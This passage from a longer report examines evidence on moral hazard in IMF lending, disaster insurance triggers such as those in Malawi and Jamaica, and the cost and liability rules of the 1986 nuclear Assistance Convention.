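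Russia suits such a test better than Mexico. The Mexican crisis reminded investors that emerging markets were risky, which would have raised spreads just as the rescue lowered them. By August 1998, investors already knew of this risk from the Asian crisis, and rating agencies had downgraded Russia.

According to Dreher, the researchers used spreads on newly issued bonds from 54 countries and on traded bonds from 21. They left out the months of panic and estimated how spreads depended on a country's economy, politics and credit rating, separately for the periods before and after the crisis. They then compared the spreads that the two sets of estimates implied for the same country in the same month.

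After the refusal, spreads were higher than before for countries in the same economic condition. They also responded more strongly to differences in economic health and varied more from country to country. Almost all the estimated responses to economic conditions moved in the expected direction, though only some of the changes were statistically significant. A later version, *How Do Official Bailouts Affect the Risk of Investing in Emerging Markets?* (2006), concluded that the evidence fitted investor moral hazard "at least prior to 1998".

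Other events in the same period could have had a similar effect, including the near-collapse of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management and the worsening outlook for the world economy. In later studies, Noy confirmed the result with 15 countries, but Zoli, using 32 countries and different controls, found that moral hazard had increased after Mexico's rescue and had not decreased after Russia's default.

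Zettelmeyer co-wrote both the Russian study and the paper on Mussa's theorem, which lists the Russian study among the tests that cannot separate moral hazard from useful insurance. The Russian episode is good evidence that investors had expected rescues, but it does not show whether that expectation led them to make wasteful loans.

### Bank shares and government borrowing

A rescue that raises the value of a bank's risky loans gives the bank a reason to make more of them. To look at creditors directly, Haldane and Scheibe tracked the share prices of seven British banks around 26 IMF events between 1995 and 2002, nearly all of them announcements of more lending. Over the five days centred on each event, the banks' shares beat the British market by an average of 0.61%. The largest gain was 4.25%, when the IMF approved Korea's loan in December 1997.

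In five of the ten strongest responses, the banks' market value rose by more than the total they had lent to the rescued country. Banks with large loans to emerging markets in general gained the most, while loans to the rescued country made no clear difference. Haldane and Scheibe infer that investors took each rescue as a sign of further rescues elsewhere. A rescue that stopped a crisis from spreading would also have made loans to other countries safer, but the pattern remained after they adjusted for the fall in spreads, weighted by each bank's lending. But the banks' loan exposures explained only 3–4% of the variation in returns, and similar effects were harder to find in other countries' banking systems. Haldane and Scheibe also did not test whether the British banks went on to lend more.

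Gai and Taylor, in another Bank of England paper from 2004, studied governments. In 1997 the IMF gained new resources for large emergency loans, intended mainly for countries whose crises might spread. Gai and Taylor ranked 19 countries by their importance to the world financial system and followed them from 1995 to 2001. After the change, the more important countries became more likely to draw on IMF money than their economic condition alone would predict. This may mean that their governments became less reluctant to rely on the IMF, or that the IMF became more willing to lend to them. Gai and Taylor accept that they could not fully separate the two explanations.

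In *Does the IMF cause moral hazard and political business cycles?*, Axel Dreher and Roland Vaubel examined government policy in 106 countries from 1971 to 1997. Governments ran larger budget deficits and expanded the money supply faster when they had more unused room to borrow from the IMF. Debtor moral hazard would produce this pattern, but so would successful loan conditions, because governments that have used most of their borrowing room are often under IMF instructions to cut their deficits.

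Dreher's review lists 20 studies, one of which he co-authored. Of the 20, 16 reported results at least partly consistent with moral hazard. He concludes that there is considerable evidence of it among bond investors and some, though less, among governments. The count overstates the case, since most of these results would also be consistent with the IMF reducing real risks.

### Defaults after IMF programmes

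If IMF help made governments or lenders reckless, defaults might become more common afterwards. Two studies have tested whether a country was more likely to default if it had had an IMF programme in the previous five years, and they reached opposite conclusions. They are Jorra's *The Effect of IMF Lending on the Probability of Sovereign Debt Crises* (2010) and an IMF working paper by Balima and Sy, *The Impact of Bailouts on the Probability of Sovereign Debt Crises* (2019).

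| | Jorra | Balima and Sy |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | 57 | 106 |
| Period | 1975–2008 | 1970–2016 |
| Defaults | 60 | 115 |
| Main source for defaults | Standard & Poor's | Bank of Canada |
| Average chance of default in a year | 4.8% | 3.5% |
| Estimated effect of a programme | +1.5 to 2 points | −1.3 points |

Countries usually approach the IMF when they are already in trouble, so simply comparing countries with and without programmes could make the IMF appear responsible for defaults that would have happened anyway. Jorra estimated two equations together, one for entering a programme and one for defaulting, to allow hidden weaknesses to affect both. He found no sign that such weaknesses explained his result. Balima and Sy gave more weight to the countries without programmes that most resembled those with them. Before this adjustment, foreign debt averaged 70% of GDP in the programme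 group and 47% in the other. Afterwards, the averages were almost equal. Their estimate is imprecise, with a 95% range from almost no reduction to about 2.7 points.

The disagreement probably comes largely from which countries, years and defaults each study included, rather than from these methods, because the unadjusted figures already point in opposite directions. In Jorra's data, countries defaulted more than twice as often after a programme as without one. In Balima and Sy's data, the default rate was 2.7% after a programme, and their figures imply a little over 4% without one.

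Balima and Sy criticise Jorra for using only defaults recorded by Standard & Poor's, which omits countries the agency does not rate. Their result held when they used another list with only 38 defaults, so the choice of list cannot fully explain why the studies disagree. The treatment of long defaults may also matter. Jorra removed the years between a default and its settlement, while Balima and Sy counted only the first year of each default as a crisis. If they kept the remaining years as crisis-free, programmes signed during a long default would look safer than they were, since a country that has already stopped paying can hardly default again.

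Timing does not explain the studies' conflicting results either. Balima and Sy cite a model by Fink and Scholl in which rescues prevent defaults at first but lead to more later by encouraging private borrowing. Jorra, however, found a higher risk of default as early as the year after a programme began.

Neither study isolates moral hazard. The increase Jorra found could have arisen because IMF loans add to a country's debt, or because investors pull out while they can when a rescue is too small. Balima and Sy found that government debt and deficits fell during programmes, which seems to count against debtor moral hazard, but a government may behave better under IMF supervision than when it merely expects a rescue some day. Countries that have never had a programme may also expect a rescue, so comparing them with countries that have had one cannot reveal carelessness common to both groups.

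### Loans and votes at the United Nations

Steinwand and Stone observe that some critics accuse the IMF of promoting moral hazard, while others accuse it of serving investors and powerful states. The second charge, that the IMF is politically steered, is plausible because members vote roughly in proportion to their quotas, which gives the United States the most votes.

Jorra found that countries that voted more often with the United States at the UN General Assembly were more likely to have IMF programmes, even after he adjusted for debt, reserves and growth. Balima and Sy found the same for voting with the United States and with the main group of rich shareholders, using votes cast before the period they checked for programmes. Fink and Redaelli found the opposite for disaster relief, so governments may use relief to win over rivals but reserve large loans for allies.

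As with American disaster declarations, the pattern may partly reflect which governments ask for help more often. Friendly governments may also object less to the IMF's conditions. A stronger test would compare the IMF's answers to similar requests from friendly and unfriendly governments.

Political steering of IMF loans can also increase creditor moral hazard. Dreher describes a study in which Lee and Shin predicted how much each of 16 countries could expect to borrow from the IMF, based on the country's quota, the number of its nationals on the IMF's staff and its voting at the UN. Between 1998 and 2000, investors paid less attention to economic weaknesses in countries that could expect larger loans. Quotas partly reflect economic size, so the result does not reflect politics alone, but it suggests that investors distinguish between countries the IMF will probably rescue and those it may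 not.

### Argentina

In December 2000 the IMF raised its credit to Argentina to about $14 billion, and in August 2001 it proposed another $8 billion. Between the two decisions, Gopinath (2001) reported in *Is moral hazard back?* that some investors believed the IMF would cover their bets, the biggest of which was on Argentina. Argentina defaulted in December 2001. Jeanne and Zettelmeyer consider these loans a possible exception to Mussa's theorem, because Argentina already owed the IMF a lot and its trouble came from the government's own finances. If the IMF took more risk than usual but charged its normal interest rate, the loans contained a subsidy.

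The IMF took a much larger risk in 2018. With American support, it approved a $50 billion loan to Mauricio Macri's government in Argentina and soon raised it to about $57 billion, the largest loan in IMF history. It had paid out some $44 billion when Macri lost the 2019 election. Argentina restructured its debt to private bondholders the next year. A later IMF evaluation concluded that the programme had failed to meet its objectives and the government had ruled out measures that might have been critical, including an early debt restructuring. In 2022 the IMF approved a further $44 billion, mainly so that Argentina could repay the earlier loan.

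In April 2025 the IMF agreed to lend Argentina, already its largest borrower, another $20 billion, $12 billion of it immediately. Argentina soon missed a target for its foreign reserves, but the IMF waived the target and paid the next instalment. A waiver can be sensible when a government is otherwise keeping to its plan, but waivers are also what critics mean when they say the IMF does not enforce its conditions.

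The clearest case of political steering came from the US Treasury. In September 2025 the party of Argentina's president, Javier Milei, lost a provincial election, and the peso fell sharply. In October the Treasury bought pesos and agreed to a $20 billion currency swap, which let Argentina exchange pesos for dollars. Before that month's national midterm elections, President Donald Trump said the United States would not be generous if Milei lost. Financial need alone cannot explain this condition, since Argentina would have needed dollars at least as badly after a defeat. Milei's party won, and in January 2026 the Treasury announced that Argentina had repaid the roughly $2.5 billion it had drawn.

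A politically motivated loan does not necessarily cause moral hazard. If the Treasury charged enough to cover its risk, American taxpayers did not subsidise Argentina, whatever Trump's motives were. Repayment alone does not prove that it charged enough, because even a loan with a one-in-five chance of default usually gets repaid. The IMF's loans are even harder to judge, because Argentina has met its payments on the 2018 loan largely with new money from the IMF. Its repayment record will therefore be weak evidence of the size of any subsidy until it has substantially reduced what it owes.

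## Fixed rules or deliberate uncertainty about who is rescued

Investors who held Argentine bonds in 2001 had to guess whether the IMF would keep lending, and some guessed wrong. Many central bankers consider such uncertainty useful. A rescuer that expects to have trouble refusing help in a crisis can publish strict rules beforehand, or it can deliberately leave unclear whom it would rescue and on what terms. Economists call the second approach constructive ambiguity.

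### The case for keeping banks guessing

In *Lombard Street* (1873), Walter Bagehot argued that a central bank should announce in advance that in a panic it would lend freely, at a penalty rate, to anyone with good collateral. This rule would save a sound bank that had run short of cash but not one that had made bad loans, because the second bank would have no acceptable collateral. In practice, a central bank may have only hours to tell the two apart, and the failure of a bad bank can bring down good ones.

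Freixas (1999), in *Optimal bail out policy, conditionality and creative ambiguity*, weighs the cost of rescuing a failing bank against the cost of letting it fail. He finds that the decision should depend on how much of the bank's debt is uninsured. Because rescues are costly, the central bank follows a mixed strategy, rescuing some of the banks that meet this test and letting others fail, so no bank can be sure of help. *A dynamic analysis of bank bailouts and constructive ambiguity* reaches a similar result. A promise never to rescue banks is not credible, and a promise always to rescue them causes moral hazard, but when the lender commits to a mixed strategy, banks usually hold more capital and cash than the legal minimum.

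In the embankment example, the country builds as long as it expects donors to cover no more than a third of its losses on average. Donors can stay within that limit by covering half the loss after only two floods in three, without saying in advance which. They then expect to pay $1 million instead of $4.5 million, but victims of the remaining floods get nothing.

Donors must also be willing to refuse. A rescuer will choose at random between helping and refusing only if the two look about equally good. Freixas finds that when a bank's failure would cost society too much, the best policy is always to rescue it, which supports the doctrine of "too big to fail". Ambiguity therefore disciplines medium-sized banks but not the largest, which can work out that they will be saved.

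Allies can make the same calculation. An ally that puts its chance of help at 90% expects donors to cover 45% of its losses, so it does not build, even though help is uncertain. The investors in Lee and Shin's study of IMF lending seem to have made similar guesses, although the IMF had not published a list of whom it would rescue.

Discretion also invites lobbying, because without a published standard every applicant has a reason to exaggerate how far its failure would spread. In banking, White and Walther find that a regulator with wide discretion cannot carry out the best policy, because making a bank's creditors bear losses may reveal that the regulator has private bad news about the bank, and so start a run. They find that a rule requiring tough treatment after bad public news does better.

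### The IMF's lending criteria and Greece

Until 2002 the IMF's policy was close to constructive ambiguity. A clause formalised in 1983 let it exceed its normal lending limits in "exceptional circumstances", a term it deliberately left undefined. *Living with Rules* (Schadler 2016), a study for the IMF's evaluation office, counts eleven arrangements with countries in such circumstances between 1995 and 2002. In 2002 IMF staff warned that this much discretion could expose the IMF to pressure to make huge loans to countries with poor prospects and too much debt.

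That year the IMF adopted four criteria for loans above its normal limits:

- The country faces exceptional pressure on its balance of payments.
- There is a high probability that its public debt is sustainable.
- It has prospects of borrowing from private markets again while it still owes the IMF money.
- Its policy programme has a reasonably strong prospect of success.

The debt criterion mattered most for moral hazard. A country that failed it typically had to restructure its debt before the IMF would lend (IMF 2016), so private creditors had to accept less money or later payment. Staff also considered contagion, the spread of a crisis to other countries, as a criterion, but decided that it should be neither necessary nor sufficient for a large loan. Many of the directors who represent member countries feared that a contagion test would favour larger members.

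Greece tested the 2002 criteria in 2010. The IMF became formally involved in mid-April, when Greece had a large debt payment due in mid-May and senior European officials had already ruled out restructuring. Schadler found that IMF staff and managers disagreed about whether Greece could repay. They settled on the view that its debt was sustainable but not with a high probability, though few of them may have believed this. Under the criteria, the IMF could not lend on that basis without a restructuring.

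The IMF's lawyers advised that the board had no authority to make a one-off exception. Managers therefore proposed a permanent change, later known as the systemic exemption. It allowed large loans despite doubts about a country's debt when there was a high risk of "international systemic spillovers". The proposal took up three sentences in the staff report on the Greek loan. Directors had no warning of it and could not vote on it separately. None voted against the package on 9 May, but one later said he had felt "cornered". The loan was worth €30 billion over three years, the largest in the IMF's history relative to a country's quota, according to AJOT's *IMF scraps loophole allowing bigger loans to stop contagion*.

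IMF staff had forecast that Greece's economy would be 5.5% smaller in 2012 than in 2009, but it was nearly 18% smaller. Greece restructured its debt to private creditors in 2012, after repaying a significant amount, so creditors whose bonds fell due early escaped losses that those whose bonds fell due later had to bear. Even after the restructuring, public debt reached 177% of GDP in 2014, although it was originally forecast to peak at about 150% and be falling by then.

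Some still argue that the delay saved the euro area from intolerable stress less than two years after Lehman Brothers collapsed. Schadler takes no side, but she found no written evidence that staff had compared the contagion from an orderly restructuring with that from a full bailout. In July 2011 staff concluded that the direct spillovers from restructuring could be manageable with proper safeguards. Yet the IMF relied on the exemption for Greece again that month, in December, and in March 2012, when most creditors had already agreed to the restructuring. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *Two Key IMF Decisions* records that the IMF also used the exemption for Ireland and Portugal.

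The board removed the exemption on 20 January 2016. Reuters reported that the US Congress had passed legislation the previous month requiring efforts to end it. Announcing the change, the IMF (2016) acknowledged that the exemption made moral hazard worse, did not fix the underlying debt problem and might not reliably limit contagion.

### Why the debt rule gave way

The IMF relaxed the 2002 rule partly because it left a country in Greece's position with two harsh options, a deep debt restructuring or no loan. Since 2016 the IMF has had an intermediate option for debt that is probably sustainable, but not with high probability. It can lend if other financing improves the country's position, for example if private creditors agree to be repaid a little later, normally without any cut in what they are owed. New Rules for Global Finance's *Creditor Moral Hazard* recommends the same general approach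 of making early restructuring do little enough damage that creditors believe it will happen.

The rule probably did little to discourage reckless lending even before 2010, because most of the market participants Schadler interviewed were unfamiliar with the criteria. The exemption then favored countries whose default would hurt others, which was close to what directors had feared when they discussed contagion.

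The present rule also leaves room for pressure, because staff must still judge whether debt is sustainable. In 2018 they placed Argentina in the intermediate category, so its record loan could go ahead without a restructuring. A government that cannot get the rule changed can still press for a more favourable forecast. But the criteria did force staff to put their doubts about Greece in writing, which the undefined clause of 1983 would not have required.

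### Qualifying before a crisis

With prequalification, a lender decides before a crisis which countries it will help, because refusing a country is easier then than during a panic. The IMF created the Flexible Credit Line in 2009 for countries with very strong policies and a good record. A country that qualifies can borrow whenever it needs to during the next year or two, without meeting further policy conditions. The prospect of qualifying gives governments a reason to keep debt and inflation low. Corsetti, Guimares and Roubini argue in *International Lending of Last Resort and Moral Hazard* that reliable help may also make reform more attractive, since a run by investors can destroy the benefits of reform.

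Few countries have used the IMF's Flexible Credit Line. Mexico, Poland and Colombia obtained credit lines in 2009, Chile and Peru in 2020, and Morocco in 2023. Colombia was the first to draw money, taking about $5.4 billion in 2020. No country used an earlier version, the Contingent Credit Lines, which ran from 1999 to 2003.

Fear of stigma is a common explanation for the small number of users. A government may worry that investors will see applying for the credit line, or later losing it, as a sign of trouble. But the small number is weak evidence of this fear, because outsiders cannot tell which other countries would have qualified. Some may not have thought the insurance worth its annual fee, and others had alternatives. South Korea, for example, had a dollar swap line with the US Federal Reserve in 2008 and again in 2020. Poland gave up its credit line in 2017 without any obvious harm,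 so leaving voluntarily need not frighten investors.

In April 2025 the IMF suspended Colombia's access to prequalified lending while it reviewed the country's policies, so it does sometimes enforce the standard after admitting a country. However, prequalification doesn't settle what happens to countries that never qualify, which are the most likely to need rescuing. If the IMF lends to them anyway on easy terms, countries gain less by qualifying.

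### Parametric triggers and basis risk

A parametric trigger removes even more discretion. The contract pays out when a measurement, such as wind speed or air pressure, reaches a set level, whatever the damage. A government that prevents damage still receives the full payment, so it keeps all the benefit of its precautions.

In the embankment example, suppose donors pay $15 million whenever the river rises above a certain height, which has a 30% chance of happening. Every such rise causes a flood if there is no embankment, but only one in three does if there is one.

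| | Donors cover half of losses | Donors pay 15 when the river is high |
|---|---|---|
| Country's expected cost without the embankment | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Country's expected cost with the embankment | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Does the country build? | No | Yes |
| Donors' expected cost | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Total | 9 | 7 |

Donors expect to pay the same amount in both cases, but the trigger leads the country to build. The government also gains nothing by exaggerating its losses.

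The weakness of this approach is basis risk, the chance that the payment will not match the real loss. If the river reaches the trigger height but the embankment holds, the country receives $15 million even though there was no flood. If a dam bursts while the river is below that height, the country receives nothing. Using more measurements can reduce these errors, but it makes the contract harder to understand and easier to dispute.

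### Pandemic insurance in 2020

The World Bank launched its Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility in 2016, after the world had struggled to raise money quickly for the Ebola outbreak in West Africa. In 2017 it arranged up to $425 million of cover from investors and insurers. The World Bank's *Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility* (2020) lists the conditions for a coronavirus payout, including at least 250 deaths in countries that borrow from the Bank, at least 20 deaths in each of two or more countries, exponential growth in cases, and a wait of 12 weeks from the start of the outbreak.

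COVID-19 did not meet all the conditions for a payout until mid-April 2020. On 27 April, almost seven weeks after the World Health Organization had described the disease as a pandemic, the facility allocated $195.84 million among 64 poor countries, an average of about $3 million each. The total was the most the contract allowed for a coronavirus. Donors had paid $107.2 million in premiums.

The World Bank points out that the poorest countries had only 0.62% of the world's reported cases when the conditions were met. This partly defends the facility, since the money was available before most of these countries had recorded large outbreaks. But poor countries could test few people, and epidemics are easiest to contain early. The facility could not pay for preparedness, and countries without cases were ineligible even if a neighbour had an outbreak.

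The facility also had a cash fund, which a committee controlled. The fund provided $61.4 million for two Ebola outbreaks in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018 and 2019, while the insurance paid nothing. In those cases the committee's discretion was more useful to the victims than the insurance trigger.

A trigger based on deaths was also worse at encouraging prevention than one based on air pressure, because a country that contained an outbreak could disqualify itself from payment. The payments were far too small to tempt a government to let a disease spread, but a more generous scheme would have to account for that risk. The World Bank did not renew the insurance when it expired in July 2020 and closed the facility in April 2021.

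### Malawi's drought in 2016

Malawi paid the insurance arm of African Risk Capacity, an African Union agency, $4.7 million for drought insurance for the 2015–16 growing season. The insurer used satellite rainfall data to estimate how many people a drought had affected. It had to pay if the estimate exceeded 1.39 million people and the cost of helping them exceeded $58.58 million.

In May 2016 an assessment by Malawi's government, UN agencies and charities found that 6.5 million people needed food aid. African Risk Capacity's model put the number affected by the drought at 20,594, so no payment was due. Jonathan Reeves (2017) writes in *The wrong model for resilience*, a critical report for the charity ActionAid, that researchers in Malawi then found that the model assumed the wrong type of maize. African Risk Capacity acknowledged in Intelligent Insurer's *African Risk to pay-out $8m for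 drought after risk model is recalibrated* that many farmers had switched to a variety that matures in 90 days instead of 120 to 140. The shorter season left the crop less time to recover from a dry spell.

With the correct type of maize, the model's estimate rose almost a hundredfold, to about 2 million people. African Risk Capacity agreed in November to pay $8.1 million, about 2% of the response's estimated cost of $395 million, and the money arrived in January 2017. Comparing the original estimate with the official figure of 6.5 million overstates the model's error, because the official assessment also counted people who were hungry because of high food prices and the previous year's bad harvest, which the model did not cover.

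Accounts differ on whether African Risk Capacity corrected a mistake or gave in to pressure. It told ActionAid that it had not negotiated and had only changed the type of maize. A senior Malawian official said African Risk Capacity's staff had refused a review, so the government had to appeal to the organization's board. The German government, a major backer, insisted that the case should set no precedent for negotiating payments when the agreed conditions had not been met. African Risk Capacity had no established procedure for reviewing its decisions, which made it difficult to tell a legitimate correction from a political concession. Malawi did not renew its policy the next year.

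### Jamaica after Beryl and Melissa

Jamaica bought $150 million of hurricane cover in 2024 through a catastrophe bond arranged by the World Bank. Investors put up money in advance and earn interest, but lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster occurs. The contract divided Jamaica and the surrounding sea into 19 boxes, each with its own threshold for air pressure at the storm's centre, where lower pressure generally means stronger winds. If a storm crossed a box with its central pressure at or below the threshold, Jamaica would receive between 30% and 100% of the money.

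Insurance Journal (2024) reported that Hurricane Beryl crossed six of the boxes in July 2024 without meeting the threshold in any of them. Meenan calculated in *Hurricane Beryl* that Jamaica would have received at least $45 million if the storm had passed 15 km further north or its central pressure had been 10 millibars lower.

Ahmed and Rambarran (2024) argued in *World Bank Should Course-Correct for More Flexible Cat Bond Trigger Conditions* that the trigger's rigidity protected investors while leaving Jamaica exposed, and that Jamaica would pay about $42 million over four years for the cover. They wanted the trigger to combine measurements with softer criteria, such as a declared state of emergency. A World Bank official replied that there was "a trade-off", because bonds that pay out more often are less attractive to investors (Bretton Woods Project, *Jamaica's World Bank-brokered catastrophe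 bond fails to pay despite devastation*, 2024). A more basic problem with using a state of emergency as a trigger is that the government that declares it would also collect the money.

Meenan does not regard Beryl as a case of basis risk. The bond was meant for a storm expected about once in 42 years, whereas Beryl was only about the fifth most costly in 25 years relative to the size of the economy. He estimated the government's costs at $85 million to $200 million. Jamaica received $26.9 million from a regional insurance scheme and could have borrowed $207 million from a credit line it had already arranged. The credit line is a weaker argument than the storm's frequency, because a loan has to be repaid, but it did give Jamaica access to cash.

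Hurricane Melissa struck in October 2025 with much lower pressure, and the World Bank (2025) announced the full $150 million payout on 7 November. The regional scheme added nearly $92 million, according to the World Bank's *Jamaica preparedness delivers after devastating hurricane* (2025). The two payouts provided quick cash but covered less than 3% of the physical damage, which official estimates put at about $8.8 billion.

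The World Bank arranged a $200 million replacement bond in May 2026. According to the World Bank's *Third Catastrophe Bond for Jamaica* (2026), it has a 3.86% chance of paying something in any year, or about once in 26 years. Its trigger may be easier to meet than the previous bond's, but a different firm modelled the risk, so the two probabilities may not be comparable. Investors earn a margin of 6.75% a year, or $13.5 million, against an expected payout of about $5 million, so Jamaica is paying a high price for money that arrives fast and without negotiation.

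The decision not to pay Jamaica after Hurricane Beryl stood despite public criticism, unlike the IMF's debt rule and the original decision on Malawi. The money belonged to private investors under a contract that the World Bank could not rewrite alone, while the IMF's board could change its own criteria in one meeting. Jamaica also had other funds, which made the refusal easier to bear. A rule is more likely to hold if the people under pressure to change it cannot do so and if applying it does not leave victims with nothing.

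### Choosing between the designs

| Design | Dangers it reduces | Dangers it worsens |
|---|---|---|
| Constructive ambiguity | Weaker prevention by those who doubt they will be rescued | Lobbying, exaggerated threats and political steering |
| Criteria applied in a crisis | Unexplained favours, because the rescuer has to justify an exception | Pressure for optimistic forecasts, and last-minute changes to the rules |
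| Prequalification | Weaker prevention by countries close to the standard | Neglect of countries that cannot qualify, or easy rescues that make qualifying pointless |
| Parametric trigger | Weaker prevention, inflated losses and steering of the payout | Late, missing or unnecessary payments |

Constructive ambiguity is the least suitable of these for international relief, where alliances make some rescues easy to predict. A parametric trigger best preserves the recipient's incentive to take preventive measures, provided that the recipient cannot influence the measurement. But it determines only the contracted payment. If a trigger fails and millions of people go hungry, donors will still want to send food, and a government that expects this has less reason to prepare for the next drought.

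## The 1986 nuclear accident Assistance Convention: who pays and who is liable

Under the 1986 Assistance Convention, governments have agreed in advance who directs foreign helpers after a nuclear accident, who pays them and who is liable for any harm they do, but not that anyone must help. This combination makes the treaty an unusual test of moral hazard and a likely model for help after AI incidents.

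The explosion at the Chernobyl reactor in Soviet Ukraine on 26 April 1986 spread radioactive material over much of Europe. Five months later, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted two treaties at a special session in Vienna. One requires governments to warn others of an accident that could affect them. The other is the Assistance Convention, which needed only three ratifications and took effect in February 1987. The Soviet Union was among the first to join. OECD NEA's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* lists 131 parties, four of them international organisations. The clauses discussed here are from the text in the Centre for International Law's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (1986).

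### A duty to answer, not to help

Under Article 2, a state that needs help may ask any other party, the IAEA or another international organisation. The accident need not have started on its own territory, so a country affected by a neighbour's fallout can ask too. The requesting state says what kind of help it needs, and each state asked must promptly decide whether it is "in a position" to help, and on what terms. It can refuse without giving a reason. Parties must also tell the IAEA beforehand which experts and equipment they could send, but only "within the limits of their capabilities".

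Article 3 puts the requesting state in charge of the help on its territory, unless the two sides agree otherwise, while the helpers' team leader keeps immediate control of their staff and equipment. Article 8 forbids the helpers to interfere in the requesting state's domestic affairs. A foreign team may advise on a damaged reactor, but the treaty gives it no right to take over the plant or to demand that the government reform its nuclear regulator. The team's main leverage is to leave, since under Article 11 either side can ask to end the assistance at any time.

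The IAEA's Response and Assistance Network (RANET) is a register of available teams. It began in 2000 under another name, and the IAEA redesigned it a few years later because problems were keeping states from joining. According to PreventionWeb, it had 34 member states in 2019, well under a third of the Convention's parties. Even registered states do not automatically have to send anyone, according to the IAEA's *RANET* leaflet.

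The network's manual (IAEA, 2018) describes what happens after a state requests help. An IAEA officer checks which registered teams have the right skills and may send a small mission to find out what the country needs. States then make offers, and the requesting state chooses among them. Everyone involved signs an action plan covering the work, the logistics and the money. The requesting state therefore learns the price before the main teams arrive and can turn down an offer it cannot afford.

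### Reimbursement and free help

Article 7 lets the helper choose whether to charge. A state considering free help must take into account the nature of the accident, where it began, the needs of developing countries, the particular needs of countries without nuclear facilities, and "any other relevant factors". The place of origin matters for incentives because it gives a helper grounds to charge a country whose own reactor failed while helping its neighbour for free. The list does not mention negligence, though a helper could count a poor safety record, or just as easily an alliance, among the "other relevant factors".

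If the helper charges, the requesting state must repay the cost of the services and any expenses it has not covered directly. The helper can waive or postpone repayment at any time, again giving due consideration to the needs of developing countries. This helps poor countries, but it also recreates the commitment problem, because a helper can announce a charge to encourage prevention and later drop it.

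The Convention is more favorable to requesting states than the IAEA's guidelines for earlier agreements between governments, which made the requesting state responsible for the helper's costs unless the two agreed otherwise. The Convention has no such default, although the United States has declared that it expects repayment for its help unless it says otherwise or waives it.

### Immunity and claims

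Foreign experts may hesitate to enter a country where a court could jail them for a mistake. Article 8 therefore requires the requesting state to protect them from arrest and lawsuits over acts performed as part of their work, and to exempt them from tax on that work. The state must also let their equipment in duty-free, protect it from seizure and ensure its return.

Article 10 deals with harm that occurs on the requesting state's territory while helpers are at work, including deaths, injuries, and damage to property or the environment. Unless the parties agree otherwise, the requesting state:

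- may not sue the helpers itself;
- must deal with claims that anyone else brings against them;
- must cover any cost of those claims to the helpers;
- must compensate the helping side for death or injury among its personnel and for lost or damaged equipment, other than consumable supplies.

These duties do not apply if the person who caused the harm did so through wilful misconduct, an exception the earlier guidelines did not include. They still apply if the person was careless or even grossly negligent, meaning so careless as to be almost reckless.

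The protection creates its own, smaller moral hazard among the helpers. A survey team has less reason to fly carefully if it will not pay for a house it wrecks. But a state that had to bear such losses might keep its team at home, and the victims would probably lose more from the team's absence than from occasional property damage.

Article 10 does not cover damage from the original accident. If a reactor in one country contaminates another, and the contaminated country asks a third for help, the contaminated country must pay any charge for that help and take on the claims arising from it. The country with the reactor owes nothing under this treaty, though other treaties on nuclear liability may require its plant operator to pay compensation.

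### Reservations

States may opt out of the main clauses on immunity and claims when they join, and many have. The Dutch government's treaty database, Verdragenbank, reproduces their declarations under *Convention on assistance in the case of a nuclear accident*. Twenty-four states reject the claims rules in Article 10 entirely, and eight more limit them in cases of gross negligence. Together they make up a quarter of the 127 parties. Twenty states also reject the detailed rules on immunity and tax, and about a dozen others restrict them. Most of these states are still bound by a general duty to grant helpers "necessary" privileges, although Syria made a reservation to that duty too.

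The countries that have opted out include some where a major accident could begin. Of the 31 parties that OECD NEA marks as having a working nuclear power plant, seven reject the claims rules entirely: Argentina, Canada, France, India, Iran, South Korea and Spain. China, Finland, Pakistan and Sweden limit them. A helper could still negotiate protection with any of these governments, but might have to do so during the emergency.

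The United States declared that it would withhold these protections from any state that has opted out of them, to the same extent. Britain will exempt a foreign state's helpers from tax only if their help is free. Saudi Arabia will not be bound to let teams cross its territory unless it has diplomatic relations with the states concerned. Some governments also brought their political quarrels into the treaty before any of them had asked for help. Iraq, Saudi Arabia and Syria each declared that joining did not mean recognising Israel, and Israel responded to the first two by promising "complete reciprocity".

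### An invented request

Suppose thieves break open a radiation source from a hospital in a country with no nuclear power plants. The cleanup will cost $20 million, and the government asks the IAEA for help. One state sends a helicopter to map the contamination and charges for it. Another treats two patients in its own hospitals for free. During the survey, the helicopter pilot carelessly damages a house, and the team loses a detector.

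| Cost | Amount | Who pays under the standard terms | Who pays if the requesting state rejected the claims rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA fact-finding team | $50,000 | IAEA, if its budget allows | The same |
| Local transport, lodging and guards | $100,000 | Requesting state | The same |
| Helicopter survey | $600,000 | Requesting state, unless the surveying state waives the charge | The same |
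| Treatment abroad | $400,000 | Treating state | The same |
| Damaged house | $200,000 | Requesting state | Surveying state, if a claim against it succeeds |
| Lost detector | $80,000 | Requesting state | Surveying state |

Under the standard terms, the requesting state pays $980,000 for the foreign help, on top of the $20 million cleanup. If it has opted out of the claims rules, it pays $700,000, and the surveying state may lose $280,000 on a mission for which it was charging only its costs. Knowing this, the surveying state might not send the helicopter, and the opt-out saves the requesting state money only if helpers still come.

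Under the standard terms, the requesting state would still have to pay for the house if the pilot had been grossly negligent, but a state with a declaration like China's could refuse. No requesting state would have to protect him if he had wrecked the house on purpose.

### Effects on prevention and on requests

In this example, foreigners bear $450,000 of a total loss of $21.4 million, or about 2%. If the surveying state waives its charge, their share rises to about 5%. The country in the earlier flood example stopped building its embankment only when donors covered more than a third of its losses. On these figures, the Convention would change a safety decision only if the precaution was already barely worth its cost.

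The timing of foreign help further weakens moral hazard. A technical annex to the IAEA's earlier guidelines describes an early phase of a nuclear accident, lasting from hours to a day or two, when a fast response matters most and foreign help is likely to be limited. It therefore advises states and plant operators to have their own means of coping during that phase. A government that relied on foreign teams would still be waiting for them while the reactor released most of its radiation.

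However, governments can expect more aid than the Convention promises. Through a separate fund, donor governments later paid most of the roughly €1.5 billion cost of the new steel shelter over the destroyed Chernobyl reactor. If nuclear states expect similar funding after a disaster, charity hazard could arise even though the treaty promises almost nothing.

Cost and liability could also deter governments from asking for help. A poor country cannot know before it asks whether anyone will waive the charge, and it may have to take on claims of unknown size. But it can ask without committing itself, because it can reject any offer. Embarrassment may deter requests more than money does. The treaty reduces that risk by requiring both sides to protect confidential information, and helpers must try to coordinate with the requesting state before releasing information about their work. The IAEA's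 final report on a mission normally goes only to those who took part, unless they agree to share it. As a result, if neglect caused the accident, voters and other governments may never find out.

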